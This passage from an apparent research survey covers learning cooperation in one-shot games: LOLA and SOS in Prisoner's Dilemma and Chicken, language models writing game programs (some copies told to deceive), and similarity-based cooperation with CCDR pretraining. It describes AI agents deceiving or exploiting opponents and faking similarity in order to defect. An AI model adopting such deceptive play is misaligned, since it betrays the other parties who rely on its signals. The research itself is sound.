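The margins of error (two standard errors) are mostly between 0.4 and 1.2. Hutter concludes that η near 3 is close to a dominant choice, because it does about as well as any other value against every opponent. But η = 1 does equally well within the margins of error. The clearest differences are in the last column, where players do worse if they use η = 10 or 30 themselves. There is no sign of an arms race, since a developer gains nothing by choosing a larger η than the other developer. If both choose η = 3, they get close to the cooperative payoff of 30.

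This result is encouraging for LOLA, but the table includes only four values of η and one value of δ, and it leaves out naive learners and fixed programs. A player trained to exploit LOLA, as M-FOS was in the repeated game, might do better than any player in the table.

### Outmanoeuvring and crashes in Chicken

Hutter turned the game into Chicken by changing the payoff for mutual defection from 10 to −30. Cooperating corresponds to swerving, and defecting to going straight. If the other player goes straight, swerving gives 0 instead of −30, but each player does best by going straight while the other swerves.

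Two naive learners always settled on one of the two unequal equilibria, in which one player always goes straight and the other always swerves. Small initial differences determined which player got 40 and which got 0, so the average was 20.

For LOLA players, the choice of η matters much more here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Opponent η = 1 | Opponent η = 3 | Opponent η = 10 | Opponent η = 30 |
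|---|---|---|---|---|
| **η = 1** | 22.50 | 9.80 | 39.99 | 39.60 |
| **η = 3** | 33.00 | 21.17 | 39.39 | 38.80 |
| **η = 10** | 0.00 | 1.00 | 19.94 | 9.83 |
| **η = 30** | 0.40 | 1.20 | 29.43 | 19.66 |

A player with η = 3 takes advantage of opponents with both lower and higher values. It gets 33.00 against an opponent with η = 1, who gets only 9.80, and almost 40 against opponents with η = 10 or 30. Players with larger values do badly because looking too far ahead means relying on the opponent to continue in its current direction. But if both developers choose η = 3, each averages about 21, little more than naive learners get.

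SOS players also outmanoeuvred each other. One with η = 3 beat one with η = 1, which received a payoff of 0. The winner stopped simulating and committed to going straight, so the other player had no better reply than to swerve. Being able to predict the opponent is a disadvantage against a player that has made such a commitment.

When both players used the same value of η, pairs using exact LOLA were most likely to cooperate at some intermediate values. Pairs using exact SOS did no better than naive learners at any value. In the repeated version of Chicken, mutual cooperation was more common over a wide range of η.

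The worst results came from the first-order versions of LOLA and SOS that earlier papers had used. When η was large, both players ended up going straight, which gave each the lowest possible payoff, −30. Each predicted that the other would swerve, as in Willi and colleagues' version of Chicken.

This failure of SOS is surprising because its limit on the shaping term is meant to prevent such "arrogant" behaviour. But the limit only keeps the player's step roughly aligned with the LookAhead gradient, which can itself point towards a crash.

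For example, suppose a simplified game in which each player's only parameter is its probability of swerving. If both players always go straight, each one's naive gradient is +30, which favours swerving. A LookAhead player expects the other to follow this gradient and swerve with probability 30η. Going straight is the better reply if the other player swerves more than three-quarters of the time, so for any η above 1/40 the LookAhead gradient favours going straight. Both players reason the same way, so neither swerves. Hutter's players use logits, which makes the threshold for η much higher.

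This explains why the safeguard in SOS did not help. It doesn't fully explain why the exact rules avoided the crash, since exact LookAhead makes the same mistake in this simplified game.

### How much the model supplies

Hutter's experiments show that learners can find a policy similar to εGroundedFairBot, but much of the solution is built into the model. Each policy already has a setting for how often to simulate the opponent and two settings for how to respond, so the players do not have to read code or discover that simulation is useful. The cap on s prevents infinite regress in advance. The players only adjust four numbers, and εGroundedFairBot with ε = 0.001 is at one extreme of the available range.

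A formula gives the players' exact cooperation rates, so their gradients contain no sampling noise. Each player also knows the other's parameters and payoffs. Knowing the parameters is a more natural assumption here than in the ordinary repeated game, because players need access to each other's policies to simulate each other anyway. But a player who can see the other's policy still doesn't know how the other will update it, so LOLA has to assume a learning rule and a step size.

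The experiments therefore test only whether gradient learners can find and keep a conditional policy when one is easily available. Hutter's comparison of naive and LOLA players gives a clear answer for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it provides little evidence about players that have to work out for themselves what another program will do.

Learning with a general-purpose network would be much harder. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) points out that if two networks read each other's weights, at least one must take an input with at least as many numbers as it has parameters. Most successful networks have far more parameters than inputs. The paper also mentions the large number of equilibria as an obstacle. The researchers knew of no successful attempt to train general-purpose models such as neural networks under full transparency.

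### Programs written by language models

Language models can avoid the problem of reading weights because they can read and write ordinary code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's source code. Replacing a formal proof or an exact simulation with a model's reading of the code makes program equilibrium more practical, but the prediction of the opponent's behavior is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

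Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right for 88 per cent of the programs when the researchers removed comments and class names, and for 84 per cent when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. The models were less accurate on programs that made random choices. Predicting how a program will play against an opponent that always cooperates is easier than predicting how two programs that read each other will play.

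They then had copies of the language model Kimi-K2 write Python programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. They told some copies only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and others to use deception where it helped. Each game lasted ten rounds, and each program received its opponent's code while it played. After each game, both models saw the results and each other's code, then wrote new programs. Each run consisted of ten games, and the researchers did ten runs for each pairing.

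Models generally scored highest when their opponent had the cooperative instructions. The other two kinds of model exploited the cooperative models only moderately, and the deceptive models did not substantially outscore their opponents.

The programs used the opponent's code most in the first game and far less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat that responded to the opponent's moves. The models still took the opponent's code into account when they wrote the next program. A second language model, acting as a judge, classified only 9.9 per cent of the later programs' strategies as independent of the opponent's previous program.

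The experiment is weak evidence about the one-shot game because the underlying game lasted ten rounds, so the programs could reciprocate without reading each other's code, and they increasingly did so. The models' training data probably also included many descriptions of tit-for-tat, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. The Coin Game has fewer well-known strategies, and programs for it generally became more complex over time. One program simulated its opponent's reply to each possible move, but it modeled the opponent as a standard greedy player instead of running the opponent's code.

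Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful kinds of model become more common. In the Coin Game, the payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable.

In describing earlier work, they cite Hutter for the claim that transparent reinforcement learning agents do not converge to cooperation. That is true of Hutter's naive learners, but the LOLA and SOS players cooperated reliably.

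Duclaux and colleagues ran a similar population simulation of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with eight fixed programs, including an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and DupocBot.

CliqueBot was not among the eight. The benefit of cooperating was again three times its cost. Every random starting population they simulated reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. In some runs only DupocBot survived, but in most it coexisted with unconditional cooperators and a program modelled on tit-for-tat.

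DupocBot matters because it resists invasion. Defectors can take over a population of unconditional cooperators, but no program in the set earns more than DupocBot in a population of DupocBots. Two of DupocBot's outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Duclaux and colleagues assumed one answer, and when they assumed the opposite, 95.9 per cent of populations still reached full cooperation. Cooperation also generally increased when programs had more information about each other.

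The simulation shows that simple competition for payoffs can be enough to spread a program like DupocBot once it exists. These populations selected among programs that people had already written, so the simulation did not test whether a learner could invent DupocBot.

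## Guided pretraining compared with LOLA

Hutter's players learned to cooperate in a one-shot game by adjusting four probabilities in a policy that could already simulate the opponent. *Similarity-based cooperation* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies a harder problem, in which the players are neural networks with thousands of parameters and each receives only one number, measuring how different the two networks are. LOLA sometimes learned to cooperate in this setting, but short pretraining followed by ordinary learning succeeded much more often. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023 as *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*.

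### Cooperating with similar policies

Programs can rarely read each other completely. Developers may publish a model's architecture and training method, for example, but keep its weights private. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore study what players can achieve with much less information. Each player chooses a policy. A difference function then compares the two policies and gives each a number, which may include noise. Each policy determines its player's move from that number alone.

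The simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, the same ratio as in Hutter's game. If the players cooperate with probabilities c₁ and c₂, player 1's expected payoff is 1 + 3c₂ − c₁.

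Each player chooses only a threshold, θ₁ or θ₂. Its policy cooperates if the difference it perceives is no larger than the threshold, and defects otherwise. Player i perceives a difference of

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Zᵢ

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If both thresholds are 1, neither player ever perceives a difference above 1, so both always cooperate. The table shows what happens if player 1 changes its threshold while player 2 keeps its own at 1.

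| Player 1's threshold | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100% | 90% | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Lowering the threshold by 0.1 cuts player 1's cooperation by 20 percentage points, because the threshold falls and the difference between the policies also grows. Player 2's cooperation falls by only 10 points, but each of those points affects player 1's payoff three times as much as a point of its own cooperation. Player 1 gains 0.2 from cooperating less and loses 0.3 from player 2 cooperating less, so its payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. Since no other threshold does better, two thresholds of 1 form a Nash equilibrium.

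The same calculation works for other payoffs. Suppose each act of cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by G. A player who lowers their threshold by a small amount Δ then gains 2Δ and loses GΔ, so full cooperation is an equilibrium if G is at least 2. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so is any shared threshold between 0 and 1, at which players cooperate only some of the time.

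The shape of the noise distribution affects cooperation more than the amount of noise does. If the noise doubles, the players can double their thresholds and get the same payoffs. But normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so a policy with any finite threshold will sometimes defect, even against a copy of itself. With G = 2 and normal noise, players at the most cooperative equilibrium set their thresholds at the mean of the noise and cooperate only half the time.

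A player might also try to look similar while planning to defect. Oesterheld and colleagues model this by letting each player try to make its opponent perceive a difference of zero. If an attempt fails, the opponent perceives the usual value. Let f be the probability that an attempt succeeds. With G = 3 and both thresholds at 1, a player who always defects gets 1 + 3f, so full cooperation remains an equilibrium unless f is above 2/3.

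The difference function has to compare the policies themselves. Evolutionary biologists have studied a related mechanism in which individuals carry a visible tag and cooperate with others who have the same tag. If a player can choose its tag separately from its policy, it can copy a cooperator's tag and defect. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma therefore has no cooperative equilibrium when two players choose their tags and policies separately. Simulated populations still sometimes sustain some cooperation, as new tags keep replacing the ones that defectors have invaded.

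Philosophers have long debated whether someone should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy when that choice cannot causally affect the copy's. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this question by treating the people who submit the policies as the players. A person who submits a less cooperative policy causes the other policy to perceive a larger difference, so ordinary game theory applies.

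### Which outcomes are possible

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games. For any pair of strategies that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, some difference function makes that pair an equilibrium. Letting players observe a single number can therefore support every equilibrium outcome that full transparency can.

The proof uses a very artificial difference function, which equals 0 if the players submit one particular pair of policies and 1 otherwise. Each of these policies plays its part of the desired outcome when the value is 0 and punishes the other player when it is 1. This is close to CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. The theorem also permits unequal outcomes. With G = 2, one player can always cooperate while the other cooperates two-thirds of the time, for payoffs of 4/3 and 7/3 respectively.

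A second theorem shows that more natural difference functions favour equal outcomes. It applies to symmetric games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma above, in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. The difference function must treat the players alike and must never make another policy look more similar than a copy. A player must also be able to look as different as possible while playing any strategy. Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in an equilibrium if no other equilibrium is at least as good for both players and better for one.

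Much of the proof relies on the fact that a player who earns less than the other can often do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. But the theorem compares equilibria and doesn't predict which one two learners will reach. They could still end up in mutual defection, which also gives them equal payoffs.

The conditions matter. If cooperating players also have to play Chicken with each other, for example, there can be several best equilibria, each favouring a different player. Equal access to information also matters. In one of the paper's examples, player 1 always recognises a copy, but player 2 occasionally perceives a difference between identical policies and therefore defects, and these errors give player 2 a higher payoff than player 1.

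### A Prisoner's Dilemma for neural networks

Oesterheld and colleagues needed a one-shot game in which cooperating is itself a complicated task to test whether networks could learn this kind of cooperation. In a repeated game, players could cooperate for other reasons.

In the high-dimensional Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's action is a function that turns 10 numbers into 3. The function f_C represents full cooperation, and f_D represents full defection. Each output of f_C is the sine of the sum of a random selection of the inputs, and f_D is built the same way from other random selections. A network therefore has to approximate f_C to cooperate and f_D to defect.

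If the players choose f₁ and f₂, player 1's loss is

L¹ = E[d(f₁(x), f_D(x)) + 5d(f₂(x), f_C(x))] / E[d(f_C(x), f_D(x))]

Here d is the ordinary distance between two outputs, and E is the average over 50 fixed inputs x. Lower losses are better. The first term grows as player 1 moves away from defection. The second term has five times the weight and grows as player 2 moves away from cooperation.

Mutual cooperation gives each player a loss of 1, and mutual defection gives each a loss of 5. A player who defects on a cooperator loses 0, while the cooperator loses 6. Cooperating therefore raises a player's own loss by 1 and lowers the other player's by 5, a much better ratio than in LOLA's usual game. Losses can also exceed 5 when both players fail to cooperate, because a network's output may be far from both f_C and f_D.

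Each policy is a network with three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 units. Its 11 inputs are the 10 numbers in x and the perceived difference. Oesterheld and colleagues count 8,964 parameters, which includes 11 biases for the input layer. Input layers normally have no biases, so the usual count would be 8,953.

The difference function measures the average distance between the two networks' outputs at 50 test points and adds noise between 0 and 0.1. Each test point combines an input x with a possible value of the perceived difference, so two policies count as similar only if they also respond similarly to the perceived difference. Because the inputs, test points and noise values come from fixed finite lists, the researchers could calculate the players' expected losses exactly.

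### Pretraining and alternating best response

The pretraining method is called CCDR, for "Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random". Each player starts with a random network and trains it separately, before meeting its real opponent. It adjusts its parameters θ to maximise

V(θ, θ) + V(θ, θ′)

where V is the network's return in the game without noise, and θ′ are the parameters of a new random network. The first term is its return against its own copy, and the second is its return against the random network.

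When the network plays a copy of itself, the perceived difference is zero. The same parameters control both players, so any change that makes the network more cooperative also makes its opponent more cooperative. As both copies move from f_D to f_C, each one's loss falls from 5 to 1, so the first term trains the network to cooperate at a difference of zero. This resembles the self-play proof of Bertrand and colleagues.

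A random network usually differs greatly from the one being trained and does not consistently reward cooperation. The best reply to it is to defect, so the second term trains the network to defect when the perceived difference is large.

Pretraining took 100 gradient steps, each with 100 random opponents, and about 30 seconds per network on a laptop processor. In all 28 runs, the resulting policies cooperated at low differences and moved gradually towards defection as the difference increased.

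The two networks then trained against each other using alternating best response (ABR). Player 1 improves its policy against player 2's current policy, then player 2 does the same, and so on. In each turn, the learner tried 1,000 small gradient steps and kept those that did not increase its loss. The 1,000 rounds took about three hours on the same laptop.

ABR is a form of naive learning, but its gradient includes the other policy's current reaction to a change in similarity. ABR can therefore preserve cooperation if the policies already reward similarity strongly enough.

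### Results with and without pretraining

After CCDR pretraining and ABR, the players partly cooperated in 26 of 28 runs. Without pretraining, ABR generally led to mutual defection, and at least one player had a loss of 5 or more in all 26 runs.

| | CCDR, then ABR | ABR only |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 28 | 26 |
| Runs in which both players cooperated at least partly | 26 | 0 |
| Average loss over all runs | about 2.77 | 5.257 |
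| Standard deviation | about 1.19 | 0.198 |

An average loss of 2.77 means the pretrained players got about 56 per cent of the possible improvement from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The results varied widely. Even among the 26 successful runs, one player finished with a loss of 4.854, barely better than mutual defection.

The losses of the two players in each pretrained pair differed by only about 0.04 on average. Such a small gap would be expected from the uniqueness theorem, but it could also arise because both networks went through the same pretraining and started from similar policies.

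Oesterheld and colleagues checked whether the final policies were equilibria by making 10,000 small random changes to each network. In all but one successful run, no change reduced the network's loss against its opponent; in the remaining run, three changes to one network did. Before ABR, almost half of such changes had reduced the loss, so the pretrained policies were not in equilibrium. ABR found policies at least close to a local equilibrium, though the test cannot rule out a better policy further away.

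### LOLA in the same game

Oesterheld and colleagues also trained pairs of LOLA players from random networks without pretraining. They tried the same eight values, from 0.0003 to 1, for the opponent learning rate η and the step size δ. They tested every combination with both the exact LOLA rule and its first-order Taylor expansion, which made 128 settings in all. They ran each setting with five random seeds, for 30,000 LOLA steps per run.

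After the LOLA phase, the players trained with ABR for up to 500 rounds to test whether any cooperation would survive ordinary learning. At each stage, the researchers counted a run as a success if both players had a lower loss than under mutual defection.

Six of the 128 settings succeeded in at least three of their five runs by the end of the LOLA phase. The researchers ran each of these settings another 20 times without ABR. They called a success stable if both losses stayed below the mutual-defection level for the last 5,000 steps, and unstable otherwise. The average losses below cover only the successful runs.

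| Version | η | δ | Stable successes | Unstable successes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.001 | 0.003 | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 3.58 |
| Taylor | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 4.30 |
| Exact | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 4.51 |
| Exact | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4.52 |
| Taylor | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4.34 |
| Exact | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 4.67 |

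The extra runs matter because some of the 128 settings will look good by luck. The last setting in the table succeeded at least three times in its first five runs, but only once in the next 20.

LOLA's best setting succeeded in 12 of 20 runs, compared with 26 of 28 for CCDR. If the two methods were equally reliable, a gap this large would arise in only about one in a hundred such comparisons. The criterion was also easier for LOLA, since CCDR's successes had to last through ABR.

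Only two settings succeeded after ABR in at least three of their first five runs. Both had η = 0.0003 and δ = 0.003, one with the exact rule and the other with the Taylor version. Neither was the best setting in the table. In 20 further runs of each, the Taylor version had 12 unstable successes and the exact version had 9, plus a few stable ones. An unstable success is a run that ended in cooperation after ABR but had not cooperated steadily towards the end of the LOLA phase.

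The methods differ even more in how much their players cooperated. The successful LOLA runs at these two settings had average losses of 4.28 and 4.34 after ABR, so they achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement over mutual defection. CCDR's average loss of 2.77 includes its two failed runs. If those ended near 5, its successful runs averaged about 2.6, achieving about 60 per cent of the possible improvement.

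A few LOLA runs clearly succeeded. In one, with the exact rule and both η and δ at 0.001, the players learned to cooperate and kept most of that cooperation through ABR. But the same setting failed in all four runs with other random seeds. One of those runs ended the LOLA phase with losses of 4.986 and 4.928, and this slight cooperation disappeared as soon as ABR began.

When LOLA succeeded, it found policies similar to CCDR's. They differed mainly when the perceived difference was large, where LOLA's policies were far from both f_C and f_D instead of defecting exactly. Oesterheld and colleagues expected this, because LOLA players never train against random opponents. A policy that doesn't defect exactly can still discourage its opponent from becoming less similar if its response hurts the opponent enough.

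### Why LOLA was less reliable

Oesterheld and colleagues attribute the failure of ABR without pretraining to a bootstrapping problem. Cooperating with similar policies is the best reply to an opponent who does the same, but the best reply to an opponent who doesn't reward similarity is to defect. A random network is unlikely to reward similarity or to approximate f_C by chance, so neither player has a reason to start cooperating.

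The researchers emphasise LOLA's instability. A single update often changed the losses by a large amount, even in successful runs. In one relatively successful run, both players spent parts of the LOLA phase with losses well above the mutual-defection level, so the run would have failed if it had been stopped earlier. They also found that LOLA can unlearn cooperation.

These observations don't fully explain what went wrong. Sampling noise cannot be the cause, because the researchers calculated the losses exactly. Several features of LOLA described earlier may have contributed, but the experiments do not test them separately.

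LOLA may face part of the bootstrapping problem too. In the threshold game, two players with thresholds below zero always defect, and small changes to the thresholds don't change what either player does. The naive gradient and the shaping term are therefore both zero, and LOLA cannot move the players away from mutual defection. The gradients in the network game are probably not exactly zero, but they may be of little use to LOLA until the networks have learned something close to f_C and a useful response to similarity, both of which CCDR trains directly.

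Once LOLA players reach cooperation, the shaping term may also push them away from it. At a partly cooperative equilibrium, each player would still gain if the other cooperated more, so the shaping term can be nonzero there, as in the tandem game. This would explain why LOLA sometimes unlearned cooperation, and it fits the results after ABR. In the two settings tested with ABR, 10 of 20 and 7 of 20 runs without it ended in cooperation, and separate runs with ABR did at least as well. LOLA may sometimes have found policies that rewarded similarity but been unable to settle on them, whereas ABR could.

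Choosing the strength of shaping, η, is also difficult. All six promising settings had an η of 0.003 or less, although the researchers tried values up to 1. Larger values probably made learning too unstable, but such small values make the shaping term weak. LOLA's dependence on parameterisation could add to the problem, since Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA often fails with neural networks even in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

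These difficulties are compatible with the reliable cooperation Hutter found, because Hutter's players had only four probabilities to adjust, while the networks in the high-dimensional game had to learn f_C, f_D and the right response to similarity together. A closer equivalent of Hutter's experiment would give the networks f_C and f_D in advance and use LOLA only to learn how to choose between them based on the perceived difference.

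### How fair the comparison is

CCDR's designers already knew that players could sustain cooperation with policies that cooperate at low differences and defect at high ones, and they chose two training tasks that produce such policies, whereas LOLA has to find the same kind of policy from each player's own return. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the value of the right starting point than for ABR being a better learning rule than LOLA. In the control runs, ABR on its own did worse than LOLA, which supports this reading.

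The game also suits CCDR because both players have the same actions and payoffs, so a player can train against a copy of itself. If one player were a buyer and the other a seller, a copy of the buyer's policy could not play the seller, and the method would need another way to define similar behaviour.

In the reported runs, both players used CCDR. An opponent with no pretraining would probably differ so much from a CCDR player that the CCDR player would defect from the start. Separate developers would therefore have to use compatible methods, although each could pretrain its own network without access to the other's. By contrast, LOLA needs the opponent's parameters at every step, and ABR needs the opponent's policy because each player has to calculate how its opponent would respond to a change in similarity.

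Oesterheld and colleagues used earlier exploratory experiments and a theoretical analysis to choose fixed settings for CCDR and ABR, which they then ran on 28 new seeds. They also explored LOLA beforehand, and they searched 128 settings for it in the reported experiment. This search was broad, but neighbouring values of η and δ differed by a factor of about three. Extra safeguards against large updates might also have helped LOLA, because learning was unstable, but the experiment used none.

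The LOLA phase took about 20 minutes on the laptop, much longer than CCDR pretraining. LOLA's policies then went through at most half as many rounds of ABR as CCDR's, so their cooperation had less time to disappear. Neither difference explains CCDR's advantage.

A more serious limitation is that LOLA was the only opponent shaping method in the comparison. SOS reduces the shaping term near fixed points, so it might have kept cooperation that LOLA lost. POLA penalises large changes in behaviour and worked better than LOLA with neural networks in the repeated game. Methods that train over the opponent's whole course of learning, such as M-FOS, might also make progress in the early stages, when a one-step prediction offers little guidance. The result shows that CCDR was more reliable than LOLA, but not that it is more reliable than opponent shaping in general.

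All the evidence also comes from one network architecture, one way of measuring difference and one type of game, in which the benefit of cooperation is five times its cost. LOLA would discover cooperation more easily in a game with simpler actions, and both methods would have more trouble sustaining it if the benefit were lower.

The two approaches could also work together. The LOLA players started from random networks, so their results do not show how LOLA or SOS would perform after CCDR pretraining. Pretraining would supply policies that already cooperate with similar opponents, and opponent shaping might preserve more of that cooperation than ABR does. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly say that progress probably requires training methods that account more explicitly for the incentives a policy creates.

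### Where CCDR itself falls short

The pretrained players cooperated almost fully when they first met, but quickly lost part of that cooperation during ABR. Pretraining teaches a network what to do at a difference of zero and at the large differences typical of random opponents. It does not directly teach the network how quickly to withdraw cooperation as the difference grows between these two cases, and that rate determines whether the opponent has an incentive to stay similar.

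A simplified model in the paper shows how steep the response must be. Suppose each policy's probability of cooperating falls in a straight line from 1 at a perceived difference of 0 to 0 at a difference of a. The difference function compares the policies over the range from 0 to K and adds noise between 0 and ε, where ε is smaller than both a and K. Two such policies form an equilibrium if and only if

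1 + aK/ε ≤ G

To see why, suppose player 1 changes its policy enough to raise the measured difference by Δ. Player 2 then cooperates less by Δ/a, which lowers player 1's payoff by GΔ/a. Player 1 also perceives the larger difference, so it cooperates less by Δ/a too, which raises its payoff by Δ/a. It can gain up to another KΔ/ε by changing its behaviour only at the differences it will perceive, because the measure averages the change over the whole range K. The condition is that these two gains together do not exceed the loss. For G = 5 and K = 2ε, a can be at most 2, because a policy with a larger a withdraws cooperation more gradually and gives its opponent a reason to defect more.

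The measure used in the network experiment may have made such deviations easier. If two networks are almost identical, the differences they perceive are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so about a fifth of them are below 0.02. But each of the 50 perceived differences used as test points is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 0.1, so on average only one is below 0.02. A network could therefore cooperate less at the smallest differences without looking much less similar. This may partly explain why many networks cooperated only a little after ABR, even at low differences.

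CCDR can also fail in games where the best reply to a random opponent is a poor reply to a rational one, such as Chicken. With Hutter's payoffs, swerving against a driver who chooses by coin toss gives an average of 15, and going straight gives 5. Swerving is also best against a copy. CCDR would therefore teach a player to swerve against both similar and random opponents, which lets a driver who always goes straight get 40 every time.

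CCDR may produce policies whose incentives are too weak to sustain cooperation, even in Prisoner's Dilemmas where similarity could support it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe CCDR's success as only "moderately robust", based on their earlier experiments.

### Similarity signals for language models

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies how existing language models respond to information about their similarity to another player. The models differed greatly in how they used this information, although some recent ones behaved consistently across games, payoffs and prompt wordings. The paper also develops a model of the language models' reasoning in which cooperation can be an equilibrium if the similarity scores are high enough. It does not repeat the comparison between CCDR and LOLA.

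The data used to calculate the similarity score had little or no effect on how much the models cooperated, which is a problem for using similarity to sustain cooperation. In the theory above, similarity discourages defection because a player who plans to defect becomes less similar to its opponent. If the score comes from questions unrelated to the game, a model could defect and still keep a high score. The models also consistently judged themselves highly similar to another model after reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. A model that judges similarity this way may cooperate with an opponent that plans to defect.
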